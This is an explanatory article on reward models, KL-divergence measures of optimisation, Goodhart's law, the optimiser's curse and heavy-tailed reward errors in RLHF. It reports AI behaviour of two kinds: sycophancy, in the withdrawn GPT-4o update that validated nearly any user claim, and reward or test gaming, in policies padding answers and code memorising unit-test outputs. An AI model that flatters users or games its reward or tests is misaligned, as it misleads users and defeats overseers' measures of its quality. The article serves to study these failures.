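# Why learned reward models are less reliable than clearly defined loss functions

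## Losses, metrics and reward models

A reward model is a neural network that rates the quality of a piece of work with a single number. The work is usually a text, which the model reads together with the request that prompted it. Engineers fit the network to human judgements and then train a second system to produce work that scores highly. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

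Engineers are more cautious when optimising against a reward model than when minimising a clearly defined loss function. An engineer fitting a model of house prices by squared error can let training run for weeks, occasionally checking the model on sales kept out of the training data. When training a chatbot to maximise a reward model's score, engineers usually stop early or keep the chatbot close to its starting point, even though the score is still rising.

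A loss function is a formula that training minimises. Squared error is a familiar example. If a forecast gives 18 degrees and the day reaches 21, the loss is 3 squared, or 9. Cross-entropy is a loss function for forecasts given as probabilities. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. On a wet day, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one who gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

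A metric is any function that scores outputs, whether or not anyone trains on it. The number of misspelt words in a dictation test is a metric.

A policy is the system being optimised, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs. For example, the word suggestions on a phone keyboard come from a small policy that might give "tomorrow" a probability of 0.4 and "later" 0.3 after "see you". An optimiser is the procedure that changes the policy, or picks among its outputs, to improve a number. A cook who alters the salt a little after each tasting and keeps the changes that diners like is optimising a recipe.

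The last term, proxy, means the objective that the optimiser works on, as opposed to what people want. Exam results are a proxy for learning. A thumbs-up in a chatbot is a proxy for having helped the user, but the two can differ greatly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on a reward model fitted to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated chatbot validated nearly anything, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on the same subject as his book, recounts that the offline benchmarks had looked good and that users in trial comparisons had preferred the new version. Some expert testers had reported that it felt off.

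### From comparisons to a score

Engineers accept a learned reward model as a proxy because people cannot model their own preferences precisely enough to, in Lambert's words, "write clearly defined loss functions to optimize against". But people can say which of two answers is better, and engineers can train a reward model on many such choices to score answers.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set out the procedure in a form that later work has largely kept. They trained a language model to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts, collected summaries from it and several other sources, and paid labellers to pick the better of two summaries of the same post. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. Even with careful instructions, labellers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a test set of pairs, and the researchers agreed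 with one another on 73%.

To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of the summarising model and added a final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a post and a summary. No labeller had ever supplied such a number. The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, which chess ratings also use on a different scale. It gives the probability that a person prefers the first of two outputs as

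P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a reward model gives two outputs scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first output 73% of the time. Training then applies cross-entropy to that prediction. If the labeller chose the first output, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the training step widens the gap between the scores. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the training step narrows the gap by a larger amount. Over many labellers who split 73 to 27 on this pair, the average loss is lowest when the difference in scores is about 1.

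The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would produce the same forecast and loss as scores of 2 and 1, so a reward model's raw score has no zero point and no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged 0.

A reward model, like a model of house prices, is trained with an exactly defined loss function and can be tested on data kept out of training. Problems arise when its output r becomes the objective for another system, because r is only an estimate of what people prefer. The cross-entropy loss measured how well r predicted labellers' choices between the summaries they were shown. A policy trained to raise r will write different summaries, which no labeller has compared.

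### Two ways to optimise against a reward model

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the summarisation work, the policy wrote a summary one fragment of a word at a time, the reward model scored the finished text, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the network's weights to make high-scoring summaries more probable. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the bare score as the reward. They subtracted a penalty:

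reward = r − β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy).

Suppose the trained policy is 20 times as likely as the starting policy to write a certain summary. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so if β is set at 0.05 for illustration, the penalty lowers the summary's score by 0.15. The penalty was meant to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. Researchers can then repeat the three steps (collect comparisons, fit the reward model, optimise the policy) with new summaries from the trained policy.

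The procedure worked well in this case. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate human summaries, they did so 43% of the time.

The other method, best-of-n, does not change the model's weights. The user draws n outputs for the same request and keeps the one with the highest score on the metric. The method is crude and takes n times as much computing per answer, but it competes well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser. Picking the best of 64 answers beat the version that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, possibly in part because the model visits many more websites in 64 attempts than in one. Even the best of 4 gave a clear gain in human preference.

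### Measuring the amount of optimisation

To compare a light use of either method with a heavy one, researchers measure how far the new policy has moved from the old. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy q and a starting policy p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of log(q(y) / p(y)).

The KL divergence is how much more likely the new policy is to produce its own outputs than the old policy was, averaged on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

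A simple filter gives a feel for the size. Someone who keeps redrawing until an answer falls in the top 1% by score makes every surviving answer 100 times likelier than before, so the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 is a slightly weaker filter, because the best of 100 draws still falls outside the top 1% in about 37% of cases. Its divergence is 3.6 nats. The general formula for best-of-n is

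KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each output has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below it. The rank of a single draw is spread evenly over that range. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n, so its density at u is n × u^(n−1). This density is also the ratio of the new policy's probability to the starting policy's. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the winning draw, so the KL divergence of the new policy from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

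The same reasoning gives the win rate, the chance that the chosen output outscores a new draw from the starting policy. The new draw has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest among all n + 1 draws, so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

| n | KL from the starting policy (nats) | Win rate on the metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
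| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | above 99.99% |

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that best-of-n sampling has a nearly optimal win rate for how far it moves from the original model. At equal divergence, the best possible win rate is less than one percentage point higher, and the gap is widest at n = 2. But the metric's own score decides which text wins, and the derivation doesn't depend on the metric's quality, so a metric that assigned every text a fixed random number would produce the same figures.

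Both formulas also assume that no two draws tie. Papers quoted the KL formula as exact for years, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At any n, best-of-n can at most choose the good output every time, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit. The error can be large for one-word answers but hardly matters for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output, so if no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

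KL divergence does not put reinforcement learning and best-of-n on a common scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for a similar gain. Some of that movement leaves the reward unchanged. A divergence of 10 nats therefore corresponds to heavy use of best-of-n, with n near 60,000, but to a fairly ordinary run of reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, its summarisation policies typically reached about 10 nats through reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall.

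### Goodhart's law and the difference from overfitting

That fall is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular wording came two decades later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The original fits reward models more closely, because a reward model learns a statistical regularity between features of texts and labellers' choices.

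Long training on squared error can cause overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An engineer can easily detect this by computing the same squared error on house sales the network has not seen and checking whether it rises. The same kind of check does not detect overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy score still climbs while true quality drops. As Lambert explains, the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, and it earns a higher score on held-out requests as well. Because the fault lies in the score itself, detecting it requires an outside judgement, such as new human comparisons, which cost far more than applying a formula to stored data again.

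Lambert concludes that overoptimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation. This is true of the policy but less clearly true of the reward model, which may give a bad text a high score because it generalised badly from the pairs that people labelled. In other cases, the reward model accurately predicts the labellers' choices, but the labellers rewarded the wrong thing, as ChatGPT users may have done with their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. More labelled comparisons could correct the poor generalisation, but they would reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

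## Two kinds of error: the wrong objective and the imperfectly learned one

Three quantities separate a reward model's own mistakes from those it has learned from its labellers. Let U be how good an output is for the people who will use it, T the judgement that labellers would give it on average, and R the reward model's score. Then

U − R = (U − T) + (T − R).

U − T is the specification error, the difference between what people want and what the labels express. T − R is the learning error, the difference between the labellers' judgement and the model's prediction of it. Suppose a chatbot answers a medical question fluently but gets a dose wrong, so its answer is worth 2 out of 10. Labellers without medical training would give it 7, and the reward model gives it 8. The specification error is −5, the learning error is −1, and the reward model overrates the answer by 6 points. Another million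 comparisons from the same labellers might remove the learning error but not the specification error.

A written objective has no learning error. If the rule is to count how many facts from a list an answer contains, T is the score the rule defines and R is the score the computer gets by applying it. Unless the program has a bug, these are the same number. But the specification error can be large. The answer with the wrong dose might contain every fact on the list and score 10, which overrates it by 8 points. Engineers who choose a reward model instead accept some learning error in the hope of a smaller specification error.

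### Errors inside the labels

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) calculates the specification error for human evaluators who see only part of what happened. In one example, an evaluator judges an AI agent from its log. The log is empty both when the agent stops immediately, for a total reward of 0, and when it takes a bad course of action, for a true total reward of −(5 + r), where r is zero or more. An evaluator who sees an empty log and gives the bad course a probability of p overestimates that course's reward by (1 − p)(5 + r) on average, which is 4.5 points when r = 1 and p = 0.25. A reward model that learned this evaluator's judgements perfectly would have no learning error but would still overrate the bad course by the same amount.

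T is also harder to determine than the equation suggests, because labellers disagree. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models typically reach at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons. Part of the remaining 25–40% reflects this disagreement rather than learning error. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, a reward model that predicted the split exactly would match only 75% of individual choices.

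Labellers supply choices, not values of T, so training also needs an assumption about how judgements lead to choices, such as the Bradley–Terry formula. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examined what happens when such an assumption is wrong and a system infers rewards from people's demonstrations of a task. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small mistake about how people behave produces a large error in the inferred reward. Under further conditions, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the mistake. In experiments across several human biases and environments, the reward error consistently shrank as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour. The worst case therefore seems possible but unusual, at least for demonstrations. The paper also notes that reward learning leaves open whose reward to learn and how to combine different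 people's values, so U is not always a single number either.

### Schulman's chain of approximations

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who then led a team working on ChatGPT, placed these errors in a wider context in a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2023. People care about a true objective that is hard to compute or estimate, so they build a "locally-valid approximation" and optimise that. In the talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of such approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the result people want and the one they get.

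For a chatbot, paid labellers' judgements stand in for what users want, a finite set of comparisons stands in for those judgements, and a reward model stands in for the comparisons. Engineers then train a policy to score well on the reward model. *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, an account of the talk in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, stresses the first step, where engineers assume that ratings collected in a controlled setting mirror what users want. If the ratings don't match what users want, that is specification error. Learning error enters later, between the labellers' judgements and the reward model.

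Because the approximation is only locally valid, a proxy that tests well near the starting point can be badly wrong farther away. Suppose that moving a policy a distance d from its starting point changes true quality by 2d − d², and that the proxy predicts a change of 2d. The two have the same slope at the start. At d = 0.1, true quality has risen by 0.19, and the proxy predicts 0.20. At d = 1, true quality peaks at a gain of 1, but the proxy predicts 2. At d = 2, true quality is back to its starting level, but the proxy predicts a gain of 4.

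### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

Learning error has several causes, which Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separated in 2007 for machine learning in general. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) defines them as follows:

- Approximation error arises because the family of functions that a network can represent may not contain the true function.
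- Estimation error arises because training has only a finite set of examples, and the function that fits them best may not be the best one in the family.
- Optimisation error arises because training may stop before it finds the function that fits the examples best.

A larger network reduces approximation error but can increase estimation error if the number of examples stays the same. To reduce estimation error, Bottou recommends using as many examples as the budget allows in *Large scale machine learning with stochastic gradient*. But more examples of the same kind help mainly with outputs of that kind. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a bound on a reward model's estimation error when the comparisons used to judge the model come from the same distribution as the ones that trained it. This condition no longer holds once the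 policy starts to write differently, and the paper derives a separate bound for a method that reweights the comparisons to account for the change.

Lambert attributes a similar list to Schulman, but "optimisation" means something different there. For Bottou and Bousquet, optimisation error comes from too little training and shrinks as training continues. In Lambert's list, it comes from training the policy too hard against the reward model, so it grows as training continues. Overtraining the policy changes which texts it writes, and so which of the reward model's errors matter, but a fixed reward model still gives any particular text the same score.

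Bottou and Bousquet's categories don't cover specification error, because they all measure the distance from a target that the theory takes as given. A short survey, *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, sorts the failures into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. Ambiguous preferences are a defect in the target, so fitting the model better cannot fix them.

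### What "clearly defined" means

Precision does not distinguish a loss function from a trained reward model, because both are fixed formulas that a computer can evaluate exactly. With any randomness switched off, the reward model gives the same text the same score every time, and a person could in principle work out that score by hand from the network's weights.

To avoid the cost of human judgements, Gao and colleagues treated the score of one frozen reward model, the "gold" model, as true quality in their experiments, and trained smaller reward models on labels from it. The gold model was a neural network like the others, but it could not be wrong within the experiments because its score was the definition of quality. U and T were therefore the same, and the entire gap between the gold score and a smaller model's score was learning error. If a company used the same gold model to judge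 answers for its customers, the model's scores would again be fallible estimates.

An objective is clearly defined when people know what its score means even for an output that nobody has checked. A squared error of 9 means that a temperature forecast was off by 3 degrees, even if the weather was unlike any on record. A reward model's score is meant to predict how labellers would judge a text, but engineers only have evidence that it does so for texts like the ones labellers compared. If the model gives an unusual text a score of 2, someone has to ask labellers to find out whether the prediction is right.

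Engineers can know what a score means without knowing whether the output is good. The practical advantage of a rule is that they can read it before optimisation starts and work out some of the ways it will mislead. Nobody has such a rule for deciding which of two poems is better, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what people turn to in such cases, "when there is no right answer".

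### Five hard cases

The rules of Go decide the winner of any finished game, even one unlike any that people have played. If the purpose is to win, U, T and R are the same and the error is zero. If the purpose is to give a beginner an enjoyable game, a program that wins every time has a large specification error. Strong Go programs also contain a learned network that estimates who will win from an unfinished position. This estimate has learning error, but the program can play the game to the end and compare the estimate with the result.

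BLEU scores a machine translation by counting the words and short runs of words that it shares with a human reference translation. If the reference is "the dog bit the man", the translation "the man bit the dog" matches all five words and three of the four adjacent pairs, but none of the longer runs. It therefore earns a lot of credit for words and pairs even though it reverses the meaning. This is specification error, and anyone who has read the metric's definition can predict it without running an experiment.

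Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the results. A pass shows only that the code gave the expected results on those inputs. A program that simply stores the expected results will pass, and optimisers do sometimes find such solutions. A suite of unit tests is still a clearly defined objective. So is a rule that compares a mathematical answer with an answer key, even if it rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

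The log-probability a language model assigns to a text is an exact property of that model. The KL penalty in RLHF compares the log-probabilities of the trained and starting policies, and for that purpose neither model's values can be wrong. Log-probability becomes a learned metric when someone uses it to measure how natural a text sounds. It then has learning error, and probably specification error too, since the most probable text is often dull or repetitive.

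When **a language model grades against a written rubric**, the score depends on how a neural network applies the rubric's words, even though the rubric makes this look like a written objective. T is the grade the rubric's writers would give, R is the grade the model gives, and they can differ on any answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that simple rules often fail where many different answers are right, as with proofs, and lists language-model judges as an alternative. Such a judge may have a smaller specification error than a rigid rule, but it brings back learning error.

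*Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) measured that learning error in simple games. A language model judged whether an agent's behaviour met a user's stated objective. Its labels were right 91% of the time in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. The labels were right only 61% of the time, with wide variation, in matrix games, where players choose from a short list of moves. Agents trained on these labels still met the matrix-game objectives 88% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the true reward.

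### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A reward model can overfit its training comparisons, which adds to its learning error. A test on held-out comparisons will usually reveal the overfitting. But overoptimisation can happen even with a reward model that has not overfitted, if the labellers prefer flattery to accuracy. Engineers may still benefit from an overfitted reward model if they use it only to pick the better of two answers.

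Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that detects some of these failures. Researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the models and scored it with both. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on the model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. The growing gap between the scores revealed errors that came from the particular comparisons each model had seen, but it could not reveal a bias present in both halves. For example, if labellers generally overrate confident answers, both scores will rise as the policy grows more confident.

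### The argument in full

The case against optimising hard on a learned metric has five premises:

1. The learned metric has errors.
2. Some of the errors are overestimates.
3. The optimiser favours outputs with high scores.
4. In doing so, it reaches outputs unlike those in the metric's training data.
5. Nothing corrects the metric on the way.

Therefore the score overstates the quality of the optimised outputs, and their quality may fall. A reward model's score has no zero point, so "overstates" here means that the score has risen more than quality has, when both are measured on the same scale.

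Some errors in a learned reward model affect training more than others. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a request, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model's reliability varies from answer to answer, and illustrates this with answers that the model puts on the wrong side of the average. Training then reinforces an answer that it should have discouraged, or discourages one that it should have reinforced. If the model overrates an answer that really is above average, training still moves in the right direction, but by too much.

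Overestimates do more damage than underestimates because the optimiser looks for outputs with high scores. It may miss a good answer that the metric scores too low, but it will tend to select a bad answer that the metric scores too high. Even errors that average zero over all outputs therefore do not average zero over the selected ones. This effect is statistical and does not depend on the metric being a neural network.

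Learned metrics differ most from written ones on unfamiliar outputs. BLEU counts matching words in a strange translation exactly as it does in an ordinary one, whereas a reward model's learning error can grow as texts depart from those that labellers compared. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the decline in true quality worsens as the policy drifts from that data. Specification error can grow too, since word overlap may track quality well among competent translations and badly among texts optimised to match words. Optimisation does not always lead to unfamiliar outputs, however. In a matrix game with a short list of moves, an optimiser has few unfamiliar outcomes to find, which may be part of the reason agents did well there on labels that were often wrong.

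Many companies try to make the last premise false by collecting new judgements as the policy changes. According to Interconnects, Schulman cited repetitive answers as a sign of overoptimisation that this process can remove, because people reject the repetition and the next reward model learns to score it lower. HackerNoon's *The Iterative Deployment of RLHF in Language Models* reports that Schulman also discussed retraining reward models on user data to make ChatGPT less evasive and verbose.

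*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) formalizes the loop's goal as finding a reward model that resists exploitation by the policy trained on it. Each round fits the reward model to all the human data so far, and new human feedback samples its errors. This account treats human feedback as evidence of what people really want. If the labellers are mistaken, the loop reduces learning error but leaves specification error unchanged. It may even make matters worse, as users' thumbs-up ratings did with GPT-4o.

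The conclusion that quality may fall is less well supported than the conclusion that the score overstates it, because it requires more than the five premises. If a reward model gives extra points for ending with a particular harmless word, the policy will learn to use the word, and its score will rise while quality stays the same. Quality falls when the policy has to sacrifice something useful to raise its score, for example by padding a short, clear answer because the reward model scores longer answers higher. Lambert goes further and claims that "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it". The premises do not support "always", but they do count against assuming that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising, which Lambert and Calandra describe as common practice in reinforcement learning.

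## Why choosing the highest score also chooses errors

An optimiser that selects for high scores also selects for overestimates, even when every candidate is of a familiar kind. Suppose an engineer has 100 answers to the same question. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A metric scores each answer with an independent error drawn from the same distribution, so it overrates answers as often as it underrates them. The engineer keeps the answer with the highest score.

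On average, the highest-scoring answer has a score of 3.55 but a true quality of 1.77, and the difference is error. Choosing with an exact metric would have given an answer of quality 2.51. The engineer therefore gets a worse answer than the best one available and believes it is twice as good as it is.

These figures are based on the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n sampling, gives an upper bound of √(2 log n) for this average. For n = 100, the bound is 3.03 and the exact value is 2.51. Each score is the sum of two independent normal variables and has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest score therefore averages 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.55.

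### The shrinkage factor

Let X be an answer's true quality and Z the metric's error, which combines specification error and learning error. The score is S = X + Z. In the example, X and Z have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of a high score.

When the variances differ, the split follows from writing X as a multiple of the score plus a remainder:

X = bS + e.

Choose b so that the remainder e has no correlation with S. The covariance of X with S is Var(X), because Z is independent of X, and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). The covariance of e with S is therefore Var(X) − b(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero when

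b = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Normal variables with no correlation are independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. Answers that score s therefore have an average true quality of b × s, where b is the shrinkage factor. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for reward models and show that it also holds approximately for errors that are not normal, as long as they are very small.

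If the error's standard deviation is 0.5, the factor is 0.8, and the best-scoring of 100 answers has a score of 2.80 and a quality of 2.24. If the standard deviation is 2, the factor is 0.2, and the best-scoring answer has a higher score, 5.61, but a lower quality, 1.12.

### Earlier versions of the same result

Animal breeders have long used this formula, called the breeder's equation. Suppose farmers breed only from animals that weigh 10 kg more than the herd's average. If heritability, the share of the variation in weight that parents pass on, is 0.3, the offspring will average only 3 kg more than the herd. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the equation to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test best.

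The same paper shows that the effect occurs even with only one candidate. Suppose a change makes a system worse by 1 point, and a test measures the change with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The system accepts the change only if the test shows an improvement, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the test overrates the change by 1.53 points on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a point.

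Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, a name that comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), though *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* also cites a 1984 paper by Harrison and March. Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

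The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to get the highest score. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1 point and 0.07 when they differ by 3. The original paper reported the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment to the estimates, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the example of the 100 answers, this means halving every score. The engineer then expects a quality of 1.77 and gets it, but still picks the same answer, because halving leaves the order unchanged.

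The adjustment can improve the choice if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one answer scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 1/3. If true quality has a variance of 1, the shrinkage factors are 1/4 and 3/4. The adjusted scores are 0.75 and 1.5, so the engineer should choose the answer with the lower raw score.

Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1989, has the same problem in its update rule. It estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. To update an action's estimate, it adds the reward just received to the highest estimate among the actions available next, usually slightly discounted. If three actions are available next and all are worth zero, errors like those in Smith and Winkler's example will add 0.85 to the total on average. Later updates pass some of this inflated value back to earlier actions.

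Researchers call this maximisation bias. Double Q-learning reduces it by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to choose the best action and the other to value it. Because the second set's errors played no part in the choice, they are not biased towards overestimating the chosen action. Similarly, an engineer could score the winning answer again with a new, independent error. The second score would average 1.77, the winner's true quality, but rescoring only the winner would not find the better answer that the first score missed.

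### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Selecting for noise is only one of the ways in which optimisation can weaken the link between a proxy and a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: choosing high values of an imperfect proxy also chooses its noise.
- Extremal: the proxy's highest values occur in unusual conditions, where its relationship with the goal is different.
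- Causal: someone changes the proxy or one of its causes in a way that breaks its connection with the goal.
- Adversarial: an agent with other goals exploits the proxy.

The example of the 100 answers shows only the regressional effect. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of the other effects. If longer answers are better only up to a point, but a reward model learns that longer is always better, very long answers produce an extremal effect. If longer answers are better only because they contain more information, a policy that adds padding produces a causal effect, because padding raises the score without improving the answer. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because they considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy.

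Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, says it is apparently the easiest kind to beat, using Bayesian reasoning. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Bayesian reasoning can correct the estimate of the winner's quality but cannot recover all the quality lost to noise in the metric.

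### Why independent normal noise does not cause a decline

In the example, drawing more answers increases the disappointment, but it also improves the answer:

| Answers drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality with an exact metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

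The winner's true quality is always half its score, so it rises whenever the score does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) therefore calls the effect of normal errors only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the shrinkage formula. But they saw true quality fall under heavy optimisation, so they reason that either the errors did not meet the formula's assumptions or another Goodhart effect was at work.

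Independent, normally distributed errors explain why the chosen output's true quality is lower than its score, but not why true quality would decline as selection gets stronger. A decline requires errors that have a different distribution or depend on the output.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, since very large gains and losses are much more common than under a normal distribution.

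To see why the tail matters, suppose half of a model's answers are right, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. An answer that scores 10 is either a right answer with a metric error of 9 or a wrong answer with a metric error of 10. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly right.

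Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit. At a scale of 1, an error of 9 is 2.7 times as likely as an error of 10, and an error of 99 is 2.7 times as likely as one of 100. A higher score therefore gives no further evidence that the answer is right. Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, and errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely.

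| Score | Chance of being right, normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With the heavy-tailed errors, an answer that scores 100 is little better than one chosen at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* describes the same pattern. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

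Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a similar result for best-of-n sampling when quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of quality. As n grows, quality approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, levels off above the average if they are Laplace, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. In simulations with Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality always peaked and then fell before n reached 512. The theory also predicts a fall with 30 degrees of freedom, but none had appeared by n = 512. A test up to some value of n therefore can't rule out a decline at larger values.

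### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an average score above the target.

The proof constructs such a policy by making very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the starting policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, so it scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new policy that does so once in a thousand outputs has an average score more than 1 point higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013 nats. A policy that scores above a million once in a million outputs raises the average as much with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the chance of scoring above t were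 instead e^(−t), a gain of about 1 point would require a divergence of about 1 nat at either threshold.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one can't be much better. The score can therefore rise without limit while quality stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although quality only falls back to its starting level.

This theorem holds whether or not error and quality are independent. Kwa and colleagues also consider a simpler optimiser that accepts any output scoring above a threshold, and here they do assume independence. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's tail, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. The plateau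 with Laplace errors shows why an exponential tail is not thin enough.

The theorem about the KL penalty shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which may still allow quality to improve. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence near a fixed target.

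### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of words that language models read), and they also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random tokens had heavy tails.

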